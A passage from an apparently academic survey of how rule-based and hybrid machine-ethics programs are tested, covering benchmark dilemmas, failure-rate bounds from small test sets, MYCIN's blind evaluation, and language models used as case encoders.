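| Cake or Death | A robot must choose between baking a cake and killing someone, and can influence its own values | Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that learn their values |
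| Lying dilemma | A health-care robot could use lies and guilt to make a patient exercise | Discussed with the logic-based HERA library |

These dilemmas do give researchers a shared set of test cases. Nallur cites Bjørgen and colleagues (2018) in connection with the view that roboticists can use them as benchmarks to demonstrate a system's reasoning, even though such extreme situations are unlikely in real life. HERA's designers used the lying dilemma and several teams encoded trolley cases, so logic-based programs have worked through at least two of the four.

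A benchmark normally needs a fixed input and an agreed answer, and a dilemma has neither. For the trolley cases, ACORDA started from typed labels, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program started from the layout of the tracks. People also disagree about the loop track, so two programs could return opposite verdicts and both count as successes. The builders know these dilemmas before they start, so the dilemmas can't serve as held-out cases unless somebody changes them.

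The Burning Room could be a harder test for logic-based programs than another trolley problem, because it comes from a different research tradition. The dilemma arises only because the robot doesn't know how much the owner values the object and has too little time to find out. MedEthEx has no symbol for that kind of ignorance, and ETHAN's labels leave out probability, so neither program could represent the case. Exchanging dilemmas between research traditions would be an easy way to find such gaps.

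Nallur acknowledges that critics may say the four dilemmas are narrow and reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. Adding dilemmas from more domains would help with the narrowness. Nallur finds it harder to answer the objection that dilemmas are the wrong kind of test, and expects engineers to keep using them until someone proposes another objective method. Rauch mentions one attempt, SPECTRA, a proposed testbed for comparing ethical models built on different approaches.

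### Cases that nobody would call a dilemma

A collection of dilemmas will also miss many situations that a rule-based program handles badly, because people find them too easy to be worth discussing. Goodall gives an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a tree branch blocks a car's lane and there is no oncoming traffic. A sensible driver would cross the double yellow line to get around the branch, but an automated car that strictly obeys the law would wait until someone cleared it.

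Goodall suggests that a car programmed with Asimov's laws might not brake before a collision, because braking would give its passengers whiplash and so break the law against harming humans. Whether to brake is too easy a question for a philosophy paper, but the law gives the wrong answer because it doesn't weigh whiplash against the greater harm of a collision, as every driver would.

Goodall also thinks the trolley problem is fairly simple compared with driving. It involves one decision, and the consequences of each option are certain, while on a road both the exact surroundings and what others will do next are uncertain. Americans drive about 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, and Goodall expects this to produce a steady supply of new situations that require ethical decisions. Recordings of ordinary traffic would therefore be a better source of outside cases than a list of dilemmas. Most of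 the recorded cases would be dull, but nobody would have picked them with a program's vocabulary in mind.

### When an outsider describes the case

Outsiders could already try their own cases on some programs. Nallur compares ten projects, not all of them logic-based, and lists six as having code that others can download. Three had been evaluated with users and five in simulation, while four had neither kind of evaluation. The count of three is generous, because Nallur defines evaluation with users as taking place in actual human surroundings but includes Shim and Arkin's mediator robot, whose judges watched videos. Nallur compares the projects under seven headings, none of which covers who wrote the test cases.

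Nallur argues that a program with fixed rules would have difficulty with novel situations, because its designer had to choose the rules beforehand. HERA has a similar limit, since it can't revise its causal description when circumstances change. Both points follow from how the programs work and are convincing, but they don't show how often the problem occurs. To measure that, an outsider would have to encode new cases as well as download the code.

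Nallur's survey accidentally shows how much this matters when it illustrates MedEthEx with a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. According to Nallur, the patient may not foresee the consequences, so the refusal is not fully autonomous and the program advises the nurse to try again. In the original training case, the patient refuses because of his religious beliefs, and the right answer is to accept the refusal.

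Both verdicts follow correctly from the rule, because the two descriptions differ in why the patient refuses, and a short summary can easily leave out that reason. Anyone who tested the program on outsiders' descriptions would have to work out how far the results reflected the program and how far they reflected the way the patient was described.

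## How much can a few correct verdicts tell us about the next case?

A program can judge a few test cases correctly and still have a high failure rate, even if those cases are a fair sample of the ones it will be used on. If p is the share of cases that the program gets wrong, its chance of getting all n test cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on one case in five will therefore pass a three-case test about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

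Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a perfect score becomes very unlikely, meaning a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Cases, all correct | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | A published test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | The ethical governor's simulated strikes |
| 3 | 63% | ETHAN's emergencies |
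| 6 | 39% | ACORDA's trolley cases |
| 14 | 19% | MedEthEx's held-out patients |
| 28 | 10% | GenEth's questions |
| 59 | 5% | – |
| 300 | 1% | – |

The row for GenEth is generous, because only the project's own ethicist agreed with the program on all 28 questions.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that software with a failure rate above it would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may well be much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the failure rate after n trials without a failure. For fourteen cases that is about 3%, which sounds much better than the 19% bound.

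Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the maximum risk after n such operations as about 3/n, a good approximation to the exact formula when n is above 30. The error bars most researchers use don't help here, because their width is zero when every answer is correct. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such error bars are unreliable in small tests generally.

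### Why the bounds don't apply to hand-picked dilemmas

The formula assumes that testers draw cases at random from the cases the program will meet. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each case must have the same chance of appearing in the test as in real operation. To test advice on refused treatment, testers would have to sample refusals from actual wards, where patients probably turn down blood-pressure tablets far more often than life-saving antibiotics. Nobody knows how often a drone will find a convoy parked between a hospital and a taxi, so testers can't convert a correct verdict on that scene into a failure rate.

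For MedEthEx, the 19% bound is too high for patients whose situations fit the program's scales. Its 18 cases cover every description the scales allow, so there is no unseen one on which the rule could fail. But a patient whose situation doesn't fit the scales could not have been in the sample, so the bound can't be used to predict how the program would handle that patient.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't make a failure on the next more likely. Salako and Zhao point out that software failures often cluster, because the inputs that cause them lie close together. In the model they use, λ is the chance that one failure follows another, and a program with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability

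(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ is one half, the bound for fourteen correct verdicts rises from 19% to 27%. If λ is 1, one verdict determines all the others, so fourteen successes count as one and the bound is 95%. Six versions of the same trolley story are probably closer to λ = 1 than six unrelated cases would be.

Tuning a program until it passes is a bigger problem. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, study software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills and has to flag everyone under 18. In their simulation, flagging everyone with an estimated age below about 23.4 caught all 60 minors in a small test. In a test with 600 minors, the cut-off had to be 26.9, so the lower setting would have missed at least one. They warn that choosing the setting after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable than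 it is.

Rules are even easier to adjust than a cut-off. Suppose a builder tries ten versions of a rule base, each of which fails on 20% of all cases, independently of the others. Each version has a 4% chance of passing fourteen cases, but there is a 36% chance that at least one of the ten will pass. A builder who repairs the rules after each failure will eventually get a perfect score, however the program does on other cases. This is a good way to develop a program, but the final score can't then serve as a test result.

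Finally, the same people usually wrote the rules, the encoding and the answer key, so they could make the same oversight in all three. Even when a dilemma is written in ordinary prose, its author has already done much of the work of picking out what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes how authors "pre-highlight" what matters morally. They keep only the details with obvious moral weight, leaving out things like the weather and the furniture. They also use loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save" and end with a forced choice. Readers, in turn, assume that whatever an author mentions is relevant.

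The argument is about language models, but it applies more strongly to logic-based programs, whose input often contains only the highlighted features. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) adds that nobody has a general computational account of how people pick out the relevant features, so evaluations cover only the features their designers anticipated.

### What a designed dilemma can still show

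Philosophers invented these dilemmas to study people's moral intuitions. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using them to validate a program is a category mistake, because a dilemma has no right answer by design. A philosopher varies a story until people's intuitions change, then looks for the feature that made the difference. The conclusion is that if people have those intuitions, this feature explains them. Philippa Foot, for example, used the trolley problem in a discussion of abortion, on the idea that people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion.

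LaCroix also objects to benchmarks that treat popular answers as correct. The Moral Machine experiment collected nearly 40 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Matching those responses shows that a program agrees with the people who took part, but LaCroix thinks researchers too often present such agreement as a measure of how ethical the program is.

LaCroix allows that we could use dilemmas to validate a program in one case, if we already knew which moral theory was correct. This exception helps engineers who test on dilemmas more than it may appear to, because they can check whether a program follows a *chosen* theory without knowing whether that theory is correct. ACORDA's six trolley verdicts are a reasonable check of this kind.

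A few designed dilemmas can be useful in other ways. One working example proves that a computer can apply a theory that critics thought too vague to program. A single case can also show that two principles conflict, as utilitarianism and double effect do when the trolley's side track loops back. And one well-chosen case can expose an unwanted consequence of a rule, such as the tie under GenEth's driving rule that leaves a car free to steer towards a cyclist. A counterexample doesn't have to come from a random sample to refute the claim that a rule always works. Builders would learn more from dilemmas if they chose ones likely to make their programs fail.

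### A much better test, and its limits

MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, went through a far more demanding test than any of these ethics programs. It advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. Like a logic-based ethics program, it applied explicit if-then rules to a symbolic description of a case. Users answered its questions in single words or standard phrases.

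In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten real patients with meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods and its knowledge of meningitis picked difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, and no more than three could be viral. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases without changing the program.

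Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same summaries. MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote their own recommendation for each case and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges didn't know that a computer had written one of them.

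| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Without the human scores, 65% would look like a poor result. The specialists' average shows that the judges often disagreed with competent doctors too, and three of the five specialists were qualified to be judges themselves. MYCIN beat the best of the five by only two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to say it did about as well as specialists. The rating scheme would also suit ethics, because judges can accept answers that differ from their own.

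Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the main limitation. If the ten patients had been a random sample, finding no missed infections would still allow a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers defend picking the cases because consecutive admissions might not have been varied enough to test the program fully. Deliberately varied cases show how many kinds of case a program can handle, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, which a random sample would show.

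Five years later, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) used MYCIN to explain what was wrong with such programs in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. He called them "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It asked many questions about a patient, but its rules could not compare one patient with another.

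In McCarthy's example, a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, and MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that cholera damages the intestines, and the loss of fluid can kill the patient while the antibiotic is working. MYCIN made no predictions about what a treatment would do to a patient, so its rules could not account for this danger.

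The blind test could not have revealed the problem because the judges rated only the choice of drugs for meningitis, and MYCIN didn't need to represent fluid loss or death for that task. Testing it on three hundred meningitis patients without a failure would have lowered the upper bound on the failure rate to 1% for meningitis, but would not have changed its advice on cholera. McCarthy accepted that MYCIN performed about as well as experts when people used it as intended, so the two findings don't conflict.

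MYCIN did detect some inputs it could not handle. If a user entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response". That was much safer than its response to cholera. The cholera bacterium was in its vocabulary, so MYCIN accepted the input and gave advice, although the right treatment depended on something the vocabulary lacked. An ethics program can likewise reject a misspelt duty and still give a confident verdict on a case it only partly represents.

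McCarthy added that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. A human user's common sense therefore makes up for some of a program's brittleness, which supports the MedEthEx team's decision to begin with a program that only gives advice. A drone or an unsupervised robot lacks this protection.

### Do the published successes show robustness?

It is reasonable to argue that a few correct verdicts can tell us something about the next case. Many teams got the verdicts they expected, using different logics on different problems. Some of their programs have such small vocabularies that the builders could check every possible description. Vanderelst and Winfield's Nao robot ran the same code in four situations and behaved as intended in each. MYCIN, a rule-based program, matched experts on real cases that its builders hadn't prepared, and nothing about moral rules obviously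 prevents the same success.

But we can't pool the successes of different programs. The governor's two verdicts aren't evidence about ETHAN. A correct verdict is evidence of robustness only to the extent that a brittle program would have got the case wrong, and a brittle program will usually get it right if the builder picks the case.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a program is equally likely to be robust or brittle. A robust program gets any case right 99% of the time. A brittle one gets 95% of cases chosen by its builder right, but only 60% of cases chosen by an outsider. After five independent correct verdicts on the builder's cases, the reader should raise the probability that the program is robust from 50% to 55%. Five on the outsider's cases would raise it to 92%. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results will be large whenever builders choose cases that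 suit their programs.

### Does the lack of outside tests show brittleness?

This inference is better supported than the first. A program with a fixed vocabulary can't represent every case, and in several programs a missing fact makes the verdict more permissive. When researchers made a task harder, failures soon appeared. Winfield and colleagues' e-puck, for example, began to dither when it had two people to save instead of one. Nallur calls the ethics of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot extremely fragile, because a small typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities. One might also suspect that builders would have published outside tests if their programs had done well in them.

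Most builders seem never to have run such tests, usually because the program was unfinished or only a demonstration, so the lack of results is not evidence of brittleness. The suspicion would be credible if they had run the tests and withheld the results. Nallur's typing error is a different kind of weakness, which could occur in any software and which a proof or a few ordinary runs would probably catch.

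The other evidence shows that these programs fail in particular cases, but nobody has measured how often they would fail in use. The cyclist case reveals a definite fault in GenEth's rule, but we don't know how many drives would involve a conflict like that one. Counting faults wouldn't settle the question, because a program could have a dozen that hardly ever come up in a narrow job, or a single one that comes up every morning.

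### A test that could tell the difference

Testers could measure how well a program handles new cases by combining MYCIN's blind evaluation with newer methods for testing language models. For an adviser like MedEthEx, the builders would first freeze the program so that nobody could adjust the rules after seeing the cases. Nurses with no connection to the project would then describe treatment refusals they had dealt with, and the testers would draw a random sample. Two people who know the program's vocabulary but not its rules would separately encode each case. An outside panel would judge the program's verdicts mixed with those of experienced nurses, without knowing which were which.

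Each description would also come in several altered versions. Suppose a clear-headed woman refuses a second course of antibiotics for a mild infection because the first course made her sick:

| Change to the description | What should happen | What a wrong result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse mentions that the patient is a retired baker and tells the story in a different order | Same verdict | The encoders react to wording |
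| The patient has just had a strong sedative and can't say what the antibiotic is for | Different verdict | The encoders or the rules miss a loss of autonomy |
| The infection becomes more dangerous, one step at a time | The verdict changes once at most | The rules conflict with each other |
| The ward has one course left, and another patient needs it | The program refers the case to a person | The vocabulary has a gap that nobody noticed |

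The first kind of change tests whether a verdict stays the same when it should. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran such a test in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, using nine language models acting as agents in three simulated jobs. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. A logic-based program would normally return the same verdict for the same encoding, so any such instability would have to come from the encoders.

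Testers also have to check that the irrelevant changes are irrelevant, and that they are distracting enough to matter. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) added distractions to 1,000 short moral cases and had two experts check a sample of the added details. Eight language models listed much the same moral features with and without the distractions, a more encouraging result than that of Libert and colleagues. But the two teams measured different things, and a model can name the same considerations each time and still act differently. Kilov and colleagues also note that stability is little evidence of robustness if the distractions were too weak to affect anything.

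Stability isn't enough, because a program that always returns "accept" is perfectly stable. The test also needs small changes that alter the right answer, such as the sedative. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls a group of cases that experts have edited in this way a contrast set. It recommends that the people who wrote the original examples, here the nurses, make the edits.

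Another idea from Libert and colleagues is to change the danger step by step. As the stakes rise and everything else stays the same, a verdict may switch at some point, but it should not switch back. The testers don't need to agree on where the verdict should switch. Libert and colleagues also added facts that brought everyone affected, and everyone in authority, to the same view. Cases changed in this way would give an ethics test some answers that hardly anyone could dispute.

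The last row of the table needs its own score. Imagine two programs that each face 100 cases, 20 of which turn on something outside their vocabulary:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 84 | 69 |
| Wrong verdicts | 16 | 4 |
| Cases referred to a person | 0 | 27 |

Program A answers everything and gets some of the 20 right by luck. Program B refers 17 of them, along with 10 that it could have handled. A simple count of right verdicts would favour A, although B is much less brittle in McCarthy's sense. Scoring must also penalise referrals, or a program could get a perfect safety record by never answering. Testers should therefore report the two groups of cases separately and record whether the program or an encoder noticed the problem. If an encoder writes "this leaves out the other patient", the warning should not count in the program's favour.

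A robust program would score nearly as well on the altered cases as on the originals, and would refer most of the cases it could not represent. A brittle program might match the nurses on the original descriptions but do much worse after small changes, and give no sign of a problem.

The altered versions of one description are too similar to count as independent cases. To lower the bound to 5%, the testers would need 59 separate refusals and no failures. Yu and colleagues stopped at ten patients because of the time eight specialists needed to rate 100 prescriptions. At that rate, judging 59 refusals would take six such panels, though a refused antibiotic probably takes less time to judge than a case of meningitis.

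## Can a language model supply the encoding, so that new cases can be tested?

Yes, a language model can turn a stranger's description of a case into facts or formulas within seconds, so a logical reasoner can run on thousands of cases that nobody has encoded by hand. In several published hybrid systems, however, the model supplied moral premises as well as facts, so a good result may be due more to the model than to the rules.

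Suitable cases are easy to find. In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 196 cases from two websites on research and engineering ethics, each with an expert's opinion on how to resolve it. The cases include disputes over authorship, animal experiments and drug trials. But most logic-based programs need a person to prepare the input. If preparing each case took twenty minutes, one person would need about 65 hours for these 196 cases and more than 3,000 hours for ten thousand.

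In a hybrid system, the language model translates text into symbols, and a logical reasoner applies rules to them. For example, a customer of the shop with the chatbot might write, "My phone dies by noon, can I swap the battery myself?" The model would output asked(battery), and the reasoner would apply the disclosure rule as before.

### A feverish patient in two logics

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, combined two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, with the theorem prover Isabelle. In one of their cases, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The text adds two principles, that you should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. It also includes the verdict, "You ought to give this treatment", and a four-sentence explanation. The system has to show that the verdict follows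 from the rest:

1. The language model translates the premises, the explanation and the verdict into formulas.
2. The system checks the syntax and looks for contradictions among the premises.
3. Isabelle searches for a proof.
4. If it finds none, the model receives the failed step, rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

The hard part to translate is the claim that the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat. In KD, a basic logic of obligation, the model turned the whole claim into a single symbol, say r. The formula is grammatical, but the proof failed because nothing connects the truth of r to O(treat), the obligation to treat.

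Another logic, DDL_CJ, can express obligations that hold under a condition. Here the model translated the reason as O(treat / benefit), meaning that if the treatment has this benefit, you ought to give it. It wrote the reason against treating in the same form. It also added a sentence to the explanation, which says that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. In simplified notation, this became:

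O(treat / refusal not autonomous)

The explanation already says that the refusal is not autonomous, so O(treat) follows. Of the four logics that Farjami and colleagues tried, only this one produced a proof for the feverish patient. Over all 103 cases, KD did best:

| Logic | Proofs found with GPT-4o | Proofs found with DeepSeek | Syntax errors with GPT-4o | Syntax errors with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
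| First-order logic, with no operator for obligation | 40% | 43% | 3% | 4% |
| KD | 78% | 77% | 2% | 8% |
| DDLE, with conditional obligations | 51% | 60% | 13% | 17% |
| DDL_CJ, with conditional obligations | 75% | 61% | 6% | 19% |

Few of the failures came from bad syntax. First-order logic had some of the lowest syntax error rates but still produced the fewest proofs. The other failures include translations that were well-formed but useless, such as "r", and arguments with missing steps. The success rates don't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

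The experiment has serious limits as a test of moral judgment. Most importantly, the system gets the verdict in advance. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they study what explains a decision, "whatever the decision is". They also wrote most of the 103 cases themselves, adapting 15 from existing collections, and only 47 are about bioethics. They compared the logics with each other, not with a language model working alone.

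The model can also add a moral rule to complete the proof, as it did for the feverish patient. If it had been given the opposite verdict to prove, it might have added a rule that a patient's refusal takes precedence. The consistency check blocks contradictions, but a bad moral rule can pass it. A simple control would be to supply the wrong verdict in every case and count how often the system still finds a proof.

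The added rule may also be too broad. The formula is limited to life-saving treatment only if the symbol "treat" is defined that way. If "treat" covered any treatment, the rule would require treating MedEthEx's virus patient, whose refusal is not fully autonomous. The doctor should accept that refusal because so little is at stake.

### A crushed frog and a missing premise

An earlier hybrid had to reach its own answer. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, gave their system, Logic-Explainer, short statements describing wrong acts. It had to name the moral norm that each act violates, such as care, fairness or authority. For "I crushed the frog", it works like this:

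1. The system identifies the action (crushed), the person acting (I) and the one affected (the frog).
2. GPT-3.5 adds background facts: a frog is an animal, crushing is compression, and compression is a pushing force.
3. GPT-3.5 translates these facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. The builders have already supplied the rule that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care.
4. A solver tries to connect the facts to the rule. No fact mentions "physical harm", so the solver accepts words with a similar enough meaning. "Pushing force" gets a similarity of 0.823, well above the threshold of 0.5.
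5. If the solver finds no proof, or reaches a different norm from the one GPT-3.5 had guessed, GPT-3.5 adds premises and revises its guess.

The answer is right, but the reason is odd. Nudging a dog off the sofa also applies a pushing force to an animal, so the same loose match could classify that as a violation.

The 311 test statements came from ETHICS, an existing dataset of everyday moral judgments, and three people labelled the norms. The scores below combine missed and wrongly named norms, with 100 as a perfect result:

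| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone, reasoning step by step | 54.3 |
| Logic-Explainer before any correction by the solver | 55.6 |
| Logic-Explainer after two rounds of correction | 58.3 |
| People | 84.2 |

The hybrid scored four points higher than the model alone. The solver's feedback accounted for 2.7 of those points, and a better-structured prompt accounted for the rest.

Quan and colleagues report a much larger rise in "logically valid" explanations, from 40% to 65% over three rounds on the easier statements. The score for naming the right norm rose only from 52.8 to 57.6. An explanation counts as valid if the solver reaches the norm that the model guessed, so a wrong guess passes if the premises lead to it. The feedback made the two parts of the system agree more often but improved their accuracy much less.

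When Quan and colleagues examined a sample of the invalid explanations, about 82% lacked a plausible premise, so missing background knowledge was the main cause of these failures. For "I left from the prison without checking out", the model's first explanation included the premise that a prison is an institution of authority, but not that leaving this way is disobedient. A newer model would probably omit fewer such premises.

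### Delphi with ten moral principles

The hybrid version of Delphi offers better evidence that explicit rules can help on cases from strangers. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from educated white Americans. It matched 92.8% of held-out judgments from the same collection. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. But it makes mistakes that people rarely make, especially on unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

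The hybrid splits each event into parts and paraphrases it, and Delphi judges each version. Another language model infers likely motives and consequences. The system then counts words in these inferences that relate to ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain, and uses the counts to apply its rules.

A solver checks all these judgments for contradictions and uses a score to select which to drop. Dropping a judgment lowers the score by that judgment's weight and raises it by one point for every contradiction removed. Delphi's judgment of the whole event has a weight of 3, and a judgment from a rule has a weight of 1. The solver will therefore drop Delphi's main judgment only if it contradicts at least three judgments that remain, so a single rule can't overturn it. The majority of the remaining judgments determines the verdict.

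Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on morally charged questions that the public had typed into an online demonstration, with five people judging each one. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on these questions but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary held-out cases.

This is a real improvement, but the team had picked topics that were difficult for Delphi, which left more room to improve. The gain also reflects everything the hybrid adds, so some of it may come from asking Delphi the same question in several ways, which requires no moral principles.

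### How well models read unfamiliar cases

A translator has to notice the relevant facts in a text without having them pointed out. *Discerning What Matters* tested this skill in two experiments. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4o did better than non-experts on four of five measures with standard ethical vignettes. In new stories with the relevant facts hidden among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. A more recent test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* is more encouraging, because distractions barely changed the moral content of what models found.

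Researchers have mostly tested the hybrids on easier texts. Quan and colleagues used short statements. Farjami and colleagues used simple, structured explanations, and they expect ordinary prose to be harder to formalise.

The wording and order of a question can also affect a model's verdict. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, reversed the order of two options in ambiguous dilemmas, which changed 14.3% of a small model's verdicts. Training the model to argue better made its verdicts more consistent, cutting the figure to 6.6%. But the model also became less accurate at choosing the moral of a fable, dropping from 56.5% to 53.4%, and accepted the user's framing of a problem more often.

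The warning also applies to hybrids, because rewording a sentence can change the formulas. As part of their method, Farjami and colleagues look for words such as "must", "may" and "ought". "You must stop the car" correctly becomes an obligation, but "You must be exhausted" should not. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a paper on how such words affect models' normative judgments, notes that deontic logic has difficulty representing meanings that depend on context.

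A solver can catch some bad translations. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a larger model extract dilemmas from four classic works and encode each as a situation and two duties. The solver checked whether a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. This check removes dilemmas with an easy compromise. But if the model encodes the duties as "x" and "not x", the dilemma will pass regardless of the story, so the check can't show that the formulas match the text.

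### Testing the reasons as well as the answers

Researchers have proposed ways to test why a model reaches a verdict. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance means giving acceptable answers, and competence means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* warns that a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

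According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, the *Nature* paper recommends that testers write questions that models have not seen before, vary the wording and format, and change some details that matter morally and some that don't. For example, it may matter whether a lie protects a surprise party, but not whether someone tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Hybrids have an advantage in such a test, because testers can read the formulas and see whether the day of the week affected the verdict. With a language model alone, they have to infer this from its answers or trust its explanation. The advantage is smaller if the translator has already turned the story into a conclusion, such as "this lie is harmless".

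Other proposals test whether a model's judgments are consistent with one another. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model can apply one ethical stance coherently when the wording of a problem varies. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a transitivity test, which requires that anyone who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above comfort also rank honesty above comfort. Explicit rules don't guarantee that a system will pass such a test. MedEthEx's rule, for instance, can rank each of two actions above the other.

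*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise evaluates the reasoning process as well as the outcome, which still isn't the norm. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and worry that evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments on carefully prepared scenarios.

### A cure, or the same problem in a new place?

The strongest reasons to think a language model solves the encoding problem are practical. Hybrids remove most of the labour of encoding, so outsiders can supply cases in their own words, and the model isn't limited to features the builder thought of in advance. Jiang and colleagues call the older rule-based approach to AI "astonishingly brittle" when given varied real-world inputs, and a flexible translator addresses that weakness. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so a current model's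 error rate in translating cases is probably lower than those above.

The opposing argument is that the difficult moral judgments are now made during translation. In the earlier example, a man asks the shop's chatbot for his former partner's address. If he mentions that she left without telling him, a language model could identify the danger and write endangers(disclosure, partner). But the program will still return "disclose" until a rule uses the new symbol.

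If the builder also let the model write the missing rule, the program would probably protect the woman, but the moral decision would come from the model and the solver would only confirm it. If the builder instead restricted the model to the original vocabulary, the encoding would omit the danger, just as it did when a person wrote it.

A sensible compromise is to have people write broad rules, such as "do not disclose anything that would endanger someone", and have the model judge whether they apply. People would then decide openly that safety outweighs helpfulness, and the model would recognise kinds of danger that nobody listed. This would handle many more cases than the original rule, but the model would still have to decide how much risk counts as danger, which is partly a moral question.

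So hybrids do solve the problem of getting strangers' cases into a program, but they solve the vocabulary problem only as far as the rules can use what the model notices. To find out how far that is, testers could run the same cases in three ways:

- The language model gives a verdict on its own.
- The language model encodes the case, and the reasoner gives the verdict.
- A person encodes the case, and the same reasoner gives the verdict.

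If only the person's encoding leads to the right verdict, the error is probably in the model's translation. If both encodings fail, the error is more likely in the rules or the vocabulary. If the model does just as well without the logic, the logic may still make decisions easier to check, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

Farjami, Quan, Jiang and their colleagues don't report this comparison. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, provides a reference Prolog translation for every case, so testers could assess a model's encoding separately from its final answer. A similar benchmark for ethics could start with the research-ethics cases that Du and colleagues collected, because experts have already written opinions on them, but somebody would still have to encode a sample by hand.
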